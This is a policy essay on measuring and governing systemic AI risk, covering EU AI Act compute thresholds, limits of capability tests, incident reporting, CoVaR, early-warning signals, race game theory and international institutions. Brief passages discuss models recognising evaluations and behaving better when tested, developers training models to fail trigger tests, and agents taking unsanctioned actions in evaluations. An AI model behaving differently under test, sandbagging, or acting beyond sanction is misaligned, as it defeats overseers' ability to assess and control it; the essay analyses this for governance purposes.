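Article 51 therefore obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress requires it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026, although Hacker and colleagues say it is already being scrutinised for revision. The amendments that took effect that day postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer duties for general-purpose models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, so the unused model in the example would exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

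### What capability tests can show

Tests measure what a model can do more directly than training compute does, and under Article 51 their results can bring a model into the regulated group whatever its compute. The most detailed testing duties are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises it. Signatories test their models with up-to-date methods, such as question sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They define tiers of risk in advance, and if they find the risk unacceptable, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until they have reduced it.

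Such duties are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer. Only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public testing bodies had the power to act on their findings.

Tests can prove that a model has an ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). Even if the true rate is 1 per cent, someone who can try 300 times and recognise a success has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers may also miss abilities that appear only when users give the model better tools or instructions.

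The second weakness grows as models improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate *h* well, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of 50 hours completes 76 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 200 hours completes 93 per cent. If there are only ten such tasks, the weaker model still has about a one in four chance of completing nine or more, so testers could easily confuse the two.

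In 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A regulator who had set a threshold at 40 hours could not have told whether the model crossed it. Adding longer tasks would raise the limit on what can be measured, but someone has to pay skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes, which becomes slow and expensive when a task takes a month.

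Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave frontier models records of conversations and tasks from both tests and real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random test and a random real case, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. The study shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether, or how often, they use this knowledge to behave better during tests. The concern is still serious, because such behaviour would make dangerous models look safe, and repeating the same test would not correct the error. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé note on the OECD blog that behaviour in controlled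 tests does not always predict behaviour after release, so regulators need records of real use to compare with test results.

Even a perfect test would measure only the model itself. The hospital model might score poorly on every dangerous task and still endanger patients across Europe, because the danger depends on how many emergency departments would fail at the same time.

### Counting incidents

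Reports of actual harm avoid the problem of artificial tests. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. Schwab and colleagues report a sharper increase since January 2025 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news reports, but caution that such monitors give an incomplete picture.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often use leads to harm, and the share of harmful events that anyone reports. If use doubled in that year and reporting stayed the same, a rise of 55 per cent would mean that harm per use had fallen by about 22 per cent. But if use grew by half and journalists became only half as likely to report an ordinary mishap, harm per use would have doubled. The database cannot show which case is closer to the truth because it does not measure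 how much people used AI.

Evaluators are in a better position to supply an incident rate. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. This gives a usable rate of 1.9 cases per run if the institute examined only those ten runs, but not if the ten were only the runs in which something had gone wrong.

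Incident reporting is also patchy. A company that discloses a fault risks lawsuits and lost customers. A hospital may never learn that a wrong urgency score came from an AI model, let alone which one. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and SB 53 has a category of "critical safety incidents". According to Schwab and colleagues, a comparison of the two laws by Gomez and others found that neither requires reports of near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. So if 200 hospitals each notice a minor error from the same model, the overall pattern may go unnoticed, even though it matters more than any single error.

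These laws require a report when a single event qualifies, and the yearly total triggers nothing. That is sensible, because a total counts a forged photograph and the attack on Hugging Face equally. Individual reports are much more useful. If each one named the model and version involved, investigators could find the component shared by failures that seem separate.

### Measuring a connected system

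Financial economists have gone further and tried to measure how much one institution's trouble coincides with trouble for the whole system. They start from value at risk, the loss that a bank exceeds in only a small share of periods, for example one week in 100. CoVaR applies the same idea to the financial system, given the state of one bank. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, who developed the measure in *CoVaR* (2016), then take a difference:

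ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(system, when the bank is in distress) − CoVaR(system, when the bank is in its median state).

"Distress" means that the bank's loss equals its own value at risk, and the median state is an ordinary week. Suppose that the system's one-in-100 loss is 5 per cent in bank A's ordinary weeks and 9 per cent when A is in distress. A's ΔCoVaR is then 4 percentage points. For bank B, the system's loss rises only from 5 to 6 per cent, so its ΔCoVaR is 1 point. B may still be riskier for its owners, with a one-in-100 loss of 20 per cent against 12 per cent for A. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would therefore worry about B, even though A's distress goes with a larger rise in the system's loss.

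Adrian and Brunnermeier estimated ΔCoVaR from weekly market data and the balance sheets of publicly traded American financial firms between 1971 and 2013. That period contains only about 22 one-in-100 weeks. They also built a forward-looking version from features such as size and debt. By their calculation, its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that firms showed in the 2007–2009 crisis. ΔCoVaR also measures correlation, so it cannot show whether bank A's losses spread to other banks or whether all of them had bought the same bad investments.

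No one can calculate a similar figure for AI models. A bank's share price gives a rough daily measure of its condition, but hospitals, courts and power grids have no equivalent. AI models have been widely used for only a few years, and few of their failures have been large enough to study. Above all, analysts would need to know who depends on which model, for what task, and whether they could work without it.

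Nobody has a complete map of where AI models are used, because each party sees only part of it. A hospital knows its software supplier but often not the model inside the product, and the supplier may change models without telling anyone. The model's developer sees the supplier's traffic but not the patients, and treats its customer list as a business secret. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer may never learn where it runs.

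An incomplete map of which companies rely on which models can be worse than an imprecise one. Suppose that 20 software companies each serve 5 per cent of hospitals. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squared market shares, and one divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Here the sum is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, which corresponds to 20 suppliers. If 14 of the 20 companies secretly rely on the same model, the sum is 0.7² + 6 × 0.05² = 0.505, which corresponds to about two suppliers, although a regulator who counted brands would still see healthy variety.

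The obstacle is more legal and organisational than mathematical. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to keep registers of their IT contracts, which supervisors can use to look for suppliers that many of them rely on. Similar registers for hospitals and utilities would need to trace the supply chain down to the underlying AI model. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who think the AI Act still treats risk mostly at the level of individual firms and sectors, far from the system-wide view that financial supervisors take.

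### Warnings before a collapse

If nobody can map the connections, it may still be possible to notice that a system is becoming fragile. Scheffer and colleagues (2009) reviewed the idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, with examples from lakes, the climate and financial markets. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Suppose a share *a* of each disturbance remains after a week, while new disturbances of the same average size keep arriving. Over time, the variance of the system's fluctuations settles at

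σ²/(1 − *a*²),

where σ² is the variance of the new disturbances. As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold, and the time a disturbance takes to shrink by half rises from one week to between six and seven. An analyst who had only the record of the fluctuations could see both changes. For AI, such a record might show how long customer services or hospital departments take to return to normal after small outages.

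The method requires a long record from a system whose condition changes gradually. It would give no warning of a faulty update that reaches every hospital on the same morning, because nothing slows down beforehand. Fluctuations may also grow for harmless reasons, such as an increase in users. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that the typical signals often appeared anyway if researchers studied only the systems that had collapsed. A signal's appearance before past disasters is therefore weak evidence that it can predict new ones.

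Rare events make false alarms hard to avoid. Take a signal that detects 80 per cent of crises and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years. If crises occur in 4 per cent of years, the probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.04 × 0.8)/(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25,

so three alarms in four are false. If a crisis occurs in only 0.4 per cent of years, about 97 per cent of alarms are false, though the signal is as good as before. After several of these, officials may start to ignore it.

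The value of such a signal depends on the response to it. If the government shut down a widely used model after an alarm, the damage from false alarms could exceed the benefit. But even one correct alarm in 30 might justify having hospitals rehearse working without the model for a day. The Basel rule on fast lending growth also limits the harm from false alarms, because banks only have to hold some extra capital until regulators lift the requirement.

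### When sound methods disagree

Better data would reduce many of these errors, but some disagreements would remain because experts from different disciplines may describe the same risk in incompatible ways, even when each uses a sound method. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, call this the convergence problem.

Suppose a model used in many hospitals misjudges 1 per cent of patients, where nurses used to misjudge 2 per cent. An engineer concludes that the risk has halved. A network specialist concludes that the risk of a breakdown has risen, because nurses in different hospitals made different mistakes on different days, whereas the model can fail everywhere at once. A discrimination lawyer may find that most of the remaining errors affect women. All three could be right, because they are measuring harm to different things. More observations would therefore make each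 answer more precise but would not bring the answers closer together.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code of Practice nevertheless requires developers to produce a single assessment, estimating the probability and severity of every systemic risk (as the AI Act defines the term) that they have identified. They work out how each scenario might unfold after release, design tests based on it, and combine the results with what they learn from monitoring the model in use. They may give the estimate in numbers or in words. One developer could therefore call a danger unlikely but critical, another could put it at between 0.1 and 1 per cent with billions of euros in damage, and both would comply with the Code. Published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe already differ widely, and this procedure does not require companies to use the same assumptions.

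Kyrychenko and colleagues find that regulators have described the structure of such assessments in detail but given too little guidance on how to carry them out. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, also identifies uncertainties about how to implement the duties. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. Carey's description is fair, but it is only partly a criticism. Lawmakers who did not know how to measure the risk could either wait or require companies to show their reasoning, which at least produces something to examine.

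The estimates are more useful for following one developer over time than for ranking developers. If a company's new model performs a dangerous task twice as often as the old one but the company's estimate stays the same, officials can ask which assumption has changed. They could also require every developer to report a few common measures alongside its own, as banks do. This would show whether two companies disagree about the facts or only about the method, though it would not settle which discipline is right.

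### Choosing a measure for each decision

A measure that is too crude for one decision may be good enough for another, so regulators should consider the consequences of an error for each decision.

| Decision | Most suitable measure | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which developers must test and report | Training compute | A second route for widely used small models |
| Whether to release or restrict a model | Capability tests, including some by outsiders | Evidence that safeguards work in real use |
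| Which faults to investigate | Individual incident reports | Near misses, and the model and version involved |
| Where users need a substitute | A map of dependence on models | Nearly all the data |
| When to add temporary precautions | Early-warning signals | Long records and a known rate of false alarms |
| How much to spend on prevention | Ranges of probability and severity | Agreed methods |

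Training compute is a reasonable first filter because testing is expensive. If developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough examination costs $1 million, examining all of them would cost $1 billion. A compute threshold that selected 30 would reduce this to $30 million. But crossing the threshold should lead only to closer examination, since it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous or safe.

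A ban or forced withdrawal needs stronger grounds, such as a demonstrated dangerous ability together with evidence that the safeguards fail. That standard gets harder to apply as models become too capable for existing tests. When a test can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, officials should assume the model may have it and ask the developer to prove that the safeguards work.

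Regulators need a second filter, based on dependence, to catch small models that are widely used. Lawmakers could, for instance, require an examination of any model that more than a quarter of a country's emergency departments rely on, whatever its training compute. To apply that rule, health authorities would have to ask hospitals which models their software contains, and many hospitals would first have to ask their suppliers.

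## Arguments for and against international institutions

A health authority can ask the hospitals in its own country which AI models they use, but it has no power over a developer abroad. Supporters of international institutions therefore want common rules and bodies that can apply them across borders. Gabriela Ramos, a former OECD official, reports in IPS Journal (2026) that by autumn 2026, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries had proposed common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Some critics doubt that such an agency could work. Others fear what an effective one might do, or think it would not be worth its cost.

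### Why companies and countries take too much risk

Those who create a global risk usually bear only a small part of it. Suppose releasing a model three months early would earn a company an extra $5 billion but add a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, four times the profit. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it still gains financially by releasing early.

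A government could correct this by making the company wait, but governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the disaster harmed everyone equally, an American government that cared only about its own citizens would count $800 million of the expected harm and might well allow the release. (All the sums are invented.) Schwarcz's argument about banks applies to countries in the same way.

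Safety also depends heavily on the least careful developer. If ten developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Suppose nine of them cut their risk to 0.01 per cent, while the tenth skips tests to win customers, raising its risk to 1 per cent. The total risk is then about 1.1 per cent, slightly higher than before. Strict rules in nine countries could therefore achieve little if the tenth developer worked in a country without them.

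Fear of falling behind makes both problems worse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down because rival companies or countries could overtake them. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes both him and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". These are insiders' views, and Amodei's company would benefit if its rivals slowed down. But a simple model shows how such a race could continue even if nobody in it wanted to race.

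### A race between two rivals

Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because neither gains a lead and both cut corners. If one races alone, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. In the table, A's benefit comes first.

| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
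| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if B holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These payoffs leave out the risk of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. Suppose that racing by one side or both lowers each side's expected payoff by 2.

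| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B is careful, A now gets 3 from being careful and only 2 from racing, so A does best by being careful too. But if B races, A loses 2 by being careful and only 1 by racing. It is therefore stable for both sides to be careful or for both to race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. This is called an assurance game, because each side will be careful if it is sure enough that the other will be.

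Verification, meaning checks that don't rely on a party's word, can be enough to make A careful in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, if an inspector proved that B was being careful, A would still get 4 by racing instead of 3 by being careful. To change A's choice, someone would have to punish racing, and if inspectors caught half of all racing, the penalty would have to exceed 2. In the assurance game, A doesn't need perfect proof that B is careful. With these payoffs, A should be careful whenever it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too.

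Suppose A initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other country is being careful. An inspection then finds nothing. If the inspection would catch half of all secret racing and never accuses a careful country, A should raise its estimate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 per cent, and choose care, so even a mediocre inspection could end this race.

That result depends on how badly a careful country would fare if its rival cheated. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), describes American and Chinese hopes for an AI so advanced that rivals could not match the winner's advantage. If being left behind like this gave a careful country a payoff of −20 instead of −2, A would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that B would be careful too, and the inspection would have to catch over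 96 per cent of secret racing. If the lone racer's payoff also rose above 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

The outcome also depends on how dangerous each side believes racing is. If one side is careful, the other does best to be careful too only if its expected loss from catastrophe is above 1. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at about 2 per cent, and the median expert put it at about 12 per cent. If each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe, and racing accounted for the whole probability, the expected loss would be 0.4 on the lower figure and 2.4 on the higher one. One sceptic would then be enough to keep both sides racing. If B believed the lower figure, it would race whatever A did, and A would therefore race too, even if it believed the higher figure.

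The model has only two players who each choose once, but real rivals choose repeatedly. If each side would respond to cheating by racing from then on, a cheater in the prisoner's dilemma would gain 1 this year and lose 2 in every later year. Staying careful could then be the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that the other side could detect cheating and one year's lead didn't decide the contest. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race added more than 1 to A's own expected harm, A would do better to stay careful alone.

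### Complex systems and the limits of control

Some critics think trying to govern global systemic risk is futile because nobody can control a system as complicated as the world economy. Their classic text is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new interactions. Such systems are also hard to manage. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but fast-spreading failures require strict central procedures. These requirements conflict, and no organisation can fully meet both.

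Fisher and Sandberg accept much of this in *A safe governance space for humanity* (2022). They draw on a 2017 speech by Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, who said that the failures of two identical-looking banks can have very different effects on the financial system. Like Arnscheidt and colleagues, they stress that those who govern a system are part of it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials were overconfident. When they turned out to be wrong, people took this as proof of the officials' ignorance, and some refused masks or vaccines. Infections rose, and governments imposed stricter measures, which provoked demonstrations.

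Fisher and Sandberg conclude from this that governance has to change, and they propose five necessary conditions:

- **Recognition:** those in charge accept that certainty and full control are usually out of reach.
- **Flexibility and speed:** they can decide quickly and change course.
- **Integrated monitoring and action:** they watch the system's key features and act on what they see.
- **Cooperation and coordination:** individuals, groups and countries work together, since fast action is usually impossible otherwise.
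- **Resilience and preparedness:** they invest beforehand in recovering from a shock or adapting to it.

None of the five requires a forecast of the next disaster. Health workers who trace the contacts of infected people don't know who will fall ill next, but they can end an outbreak by finding and isolating enough contacts to bring *R* below 1. The cybernetician Ross Ashby argued that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways to fail. A global regulator could not hope to meet that requirement, but Fisher and Sandberg point to evidence that simple rules can be enough. Rice farmers in Bali, for example, have coped with centuries of war and political change by copying their most successful neighbours.

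Fisher and Sandberg compared 14 proposed approaches with their five conditions and found that three met them all. They preferred "adaptive policies", which planners revise as circumstances change. The scores are their own judgements, which they did not test against the record of real institutions. Most of the 14 are planning methods, which can help an agency decide when to revise its plan but can't give it the right to enter a data centre in another country. Fisher and Sandberg know of no existing system that meets their conditions, and they call simply strengthening current institutions "ill-conceived in principle and dangerous in practice".

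Wilkinson and colleagues took nearly the opposite view of existing institutions. In their case studies, governments responded to crises best when they could use institutions, experts and monitoring systems that were already in place. The two positions can be reconciled, because a new AI body could use the staff and contacts of existing organisations without copying their slow procedures.

Perrow's argument remains convincing for any safeguard that must never fail, because adaptation cannot help after an irreversible mistake. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power because he thought nobody could make it safe enough. Someone who believes that advanced AI is equally uncontrollable likewise has a reason to stop building it rather than leave it ungoverned, and stopping would take more international cooperation than supervising it.

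### Agreements that nobody can enforce

No court or police force can make the major powers keep to an agreement, so they can leave when they no longer like the terms. For example, Ramos notes that the OECD brokered a deal on a 15 per cent minimum corporate tax in 2021, and that President Trump withdrew the United States from it as soon as he returned to office.

James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the conditions for reaching an agreement on AI, which must be met before enforcement becomes an issue, are largely missing. The parties must see the same threat and agree that they need to address it, and there must not be too many of them. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and China appears to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing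 development.

A rough calculation supports his point about numbers. If each country independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a text, two countries will both accept it 64 per cent of the time, five will all accept it 33 per cent of the time, and 20 will all accept it about 1 per cent of the time. Negotiators usually respond by weakening the text until the most reluctant country accepts it. Fisher and Sandberg call this the "Law of the Least Ambitious Programme" and credit it to the political scientist Arild Underdal.

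Rivals may also negotiate in bad faith. According to Lewis, in talks on conventional arms China used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own, and it might enter AI talks mainly to slow the United States. Checking compliance from a distance is also difficult. In 1998 the US bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to chemical weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The US is home to most of the leading companies, so it has little incentive to bind them by treaty.

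The best reply is to propose a narrower agreement. In an assurance game, the parties keep an agreement because breaking it would hurt them, so they don't need an enforcer. Lewis himself attributes the nuclear agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to a fear that both sides shared. An AI agreement could similarly cover only dangers that both governments fear, such as AI systems that escape control, and only activities that inspectors can check without seeing the model weights.

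An international institution could start with two countries. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the companies behind frontier AI are overwhelmingly concentrated in the US and China, so a bilateral deal would cover most frontier development. Lewis expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to demand a place, but he thinks a small group is far more promising than the United Nations. A larger organisation can at least limit individual vetoes. Members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, according to Ramos, approve assessments of one another by consensus minus one, so a single country cannot block a report.

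A partial agreement leaves out whatever the parties cannot check. A deal on large training runs would not cover the small biological design tools discussed earlier, which a laboratory in almost any country could build. The objection is strong against a comprehensive treaty with intrusive inspections, because political conditions in 2026 were very poor for one. It is weaker against a narrow deal between the two leading powers, but only if both believe racing could seriously harm them.

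### Rules that aim at the wrong target

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology early don't know what will go wrong. If they wait until they do, companies and customers may already depend on the technology, and changing it becomes slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). An early treaty on AI could easily have the first problem. A worldwide limit on training compute agreed in 2023, for instance, would by now have the same gaps as the EU's threshold.

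Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and adaptive policies follow the same principle. In one version that Fisher and Sandberg describe, planners estimate when each measure will probably stop working, which is its "sell-by date", and choose in advance which observations will trigger the next measure. For example, an AI agreement could set its compute threshold to expire after two years unless technical experts renew it.

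A treaty can also postpone its most burdensome duties until there is evidence that they are needed. In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory suggests that the US, China and others agree now on what they will do if AI comes too close to escaping human control. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which take effect when developers find specified dangerous capabilities in a model. Such a treaty requires little of governments when they sign it, and those that think the danger is remote can sign expecting never to have to act.

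The trigger is the difficult part. Once an indicator has consequences, people start to manage it (Goodhart's law). A developer might train a model to fail the relevant test, or stop just below the limit. Governments would also bargain over the trigger, for the reasons Lewis gives. A capability limit restrains the leading country first, so its rivals would want a low limit and the leader would want a high one. Requiring everyone to stop as soon as any country reached the limit would reduce this conflict but preserve the leader's advantage.

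Adapting international rules also takes power away from governments. If 20 countries had to approve each revision, agreement would be as unlikely as it was for the original text. Some body, such as a technical committee that can update an annex, therefore needs authority to change the details without a new treaty. This makes the rules more accurate but gives more power to a body few voters have heard of.

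### A central body or several overlapping ones

Governments and companies would have reason to seek control of an agency that could halt AI development anywhere. A powerful government might use it to hold back competitors, and a large company might use it to impose tests that smaller rivals could not afford. An authoritarian state might welcome its monitoring of data centres as a form of surveillance.

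Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates, can happen without bribery. AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that regulators largely depend on what developers choose to report. They cite an estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. When the UN Security Council met in September 2026 to discuss the existential risks of AI, it heard from the heads of AI companies. According to Ramos, the only other outside speaker was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

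Power over AI can be concentrated even without a central body. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI" (Kumari, *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*). The risk that someone might capture a public agency should therefore be weighed against the fact that private companies already answer to very few people.

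Several overlapping authorities could reduce the danger of capture, depending on what each is allowed to do. Suppose any one body has a 10 per cent chance of being captured. If three independent bodies could each publish warnings, the chance that all three were captured, and a warning could be suppressed, would be 0.1 per cent. If two of the three had to agree before halting a training run, the chance that captured bodies could abuse that power would be 2.8 per cent. But if each had a veto, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one captured body could block necessary action. It therefore makes sense to let many bodies investigate and publish, require a majority for drastic orders, and give no single body a veto.

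The calculation assumes that the bodies are independent, which is hard to achieve if they hire the same experts or take money from the same companies. Overlap can also leave nobody responsible. Many members of the Security Council said the Council's work should not impinge on other UN agencies, and Ramos comments that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". Fisher and Sandberg credited dispersed authority with meeting only one of their five conditions. A workable arrangement would probably have to name one body to lead in an emergency, with limited powers that end after a fixed time.

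### What restraint costs

Slowing AI means losing or delaying some of its benefits. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution implies that caution can itself cause deaths. Fisher and Sandberg cite the example of some governments, which may have caused additional deaths by interrupting vaccination when doubts arose about AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

The loss from delaying AI depends on how much AI would contribute. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a conservative estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.5 per cent over ten years. If the same gain applied to world output of about $115 trillion a year, delaying all of it by a year would cost about $575 billion in total. A catastrophe that killed 820 million people would cost about $10.7 quadrillion at the American value of $13 million per life. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the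 overall chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.005 percentage points.

Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and it may be far too low. If AI raised world output by 10 per cent, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is still only a twentieth of the median superforecaster's 2 per cent. But this calculation leaves out medicines that would arrive a year later, and the delay helps only if people use the year to make AI safer. If it merely postponed the same danger, the world would lose just as much output for almost no benefit.

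The answer to this objection is to restrict only the most dangerous training runs or capabilities, which would leave most uses of AI untouched. Even then, the restrictions would burden some countries more than others. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many governments in the Global South care more about access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about writing rules of their own. Those countries might reasonably see a pause as a decision by rich countries to protect their lead, unless an agreement also guaranteed them access to existing systems.

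### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Ramos objects that the Security Council's briefing left out AI's social and economic effects and its consequences for workers. She lists algorithmic discrimination, growing inequality, damage to young people's mental health and online violence against women, and argues that such harms can be as serious as a loss of control over AI agents. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more bluntly that attention to existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe, and that governments should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence.

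Concerns about extinction and about wages can support the same measures, even though they compete for limited attention. Ramos wants an international AI body with an independent technical staff, mandatory risk registers and evaluations that consider AI's effects on people. Türk raised both existential risk and the concentration of power in a single speech. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by a group of former political leaders, lists mass unemployment and disinformation beside AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons. Investigators who can identify which model caused a failure are useful whether it harmed ten job applicants or ten million patients. If Kasirzadeh is right that small harms can gradually weaken a society until an ordinary shock destroys it, reducing those harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

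There are also political reasons to include present harms. The UN specialist Renata Dwan told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that developed and developing countries see the risks of AI very differently. An institution that dealt only with the fears of the richest countries would struggle to recruit the others. But adding topics makes agreement harder, and national law can deal with many present harms, such as discrimination in hiring, without a treaty. A small group of countries could reasonably negotiate limits on the most dangerous systems while a broader organisation handles social and economic effects. Ramos's criticism would then apply mainly if governments funded the work on dangerous systems and neglected the broader organisation.

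### Whether the world has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think fast progress on global rules "may only become possible" when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, for instance after AI failures freeze financial markets. In normal times, the US and China put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology, and regulators lack money and expertise. A crisis can force leaders to decide quickly and weaken opponents who usually block agreement. Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new banking rules.

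A crisis could persuade both sides that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, and so turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But it would not assure either side that the other would hold back. If each blamed the other for the disaster, trust would fall just when they needed it. Wilkinson and colleagues recognize this danger and don't claim that crises reliably produce good rules. They describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed and warn that the opportunity passes as attention moves on.

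Detailed studies of what followed the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19 cannot show that governments need a crisis to reach agreement. Testing that would also require studying agreements made in calm periods. Studying only systems that collapsed to find out which signals predict a collapse is a similar mistake.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons, are more hopeful. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The Elders, a group that includes Robinson, rejects as misleading the claims that AI moves too fast to regulate or that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. In 2025 Robinson also signed the AI Red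 Lines campaign's call for enforceable bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. The call cited agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

These precedents support Robinson and Üzümcü only in part. Nuclear diplomacy gained much of its urgency from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The ban on biological weapons followed no comparable disaster, so a crisis is not always necessary, but the ban has no inspection system. The UN's declaration on human cloning is not binding. UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013, before chatbots arrived, and more than a decade later Goldberg and Dwan were discussing a setback to talks on a binding treaty. Countries can apparently agree to prohibit something before it causes a disaster, but they have had more trouble agreeing to checks on compliance.

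The Cuban example also shows that a scare can be enough, since the crisis ended without a nuclear explosion. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been the kind of event that Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind. It contributed to new alarm about AI, and Ramos reports that the US and China are said to be working on an emergency mechanism. But a scare evidently does not persuade everyone. Finkel writes in *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?* that President Trump dismissed as a hoax warnings that AI might destroy humanity.

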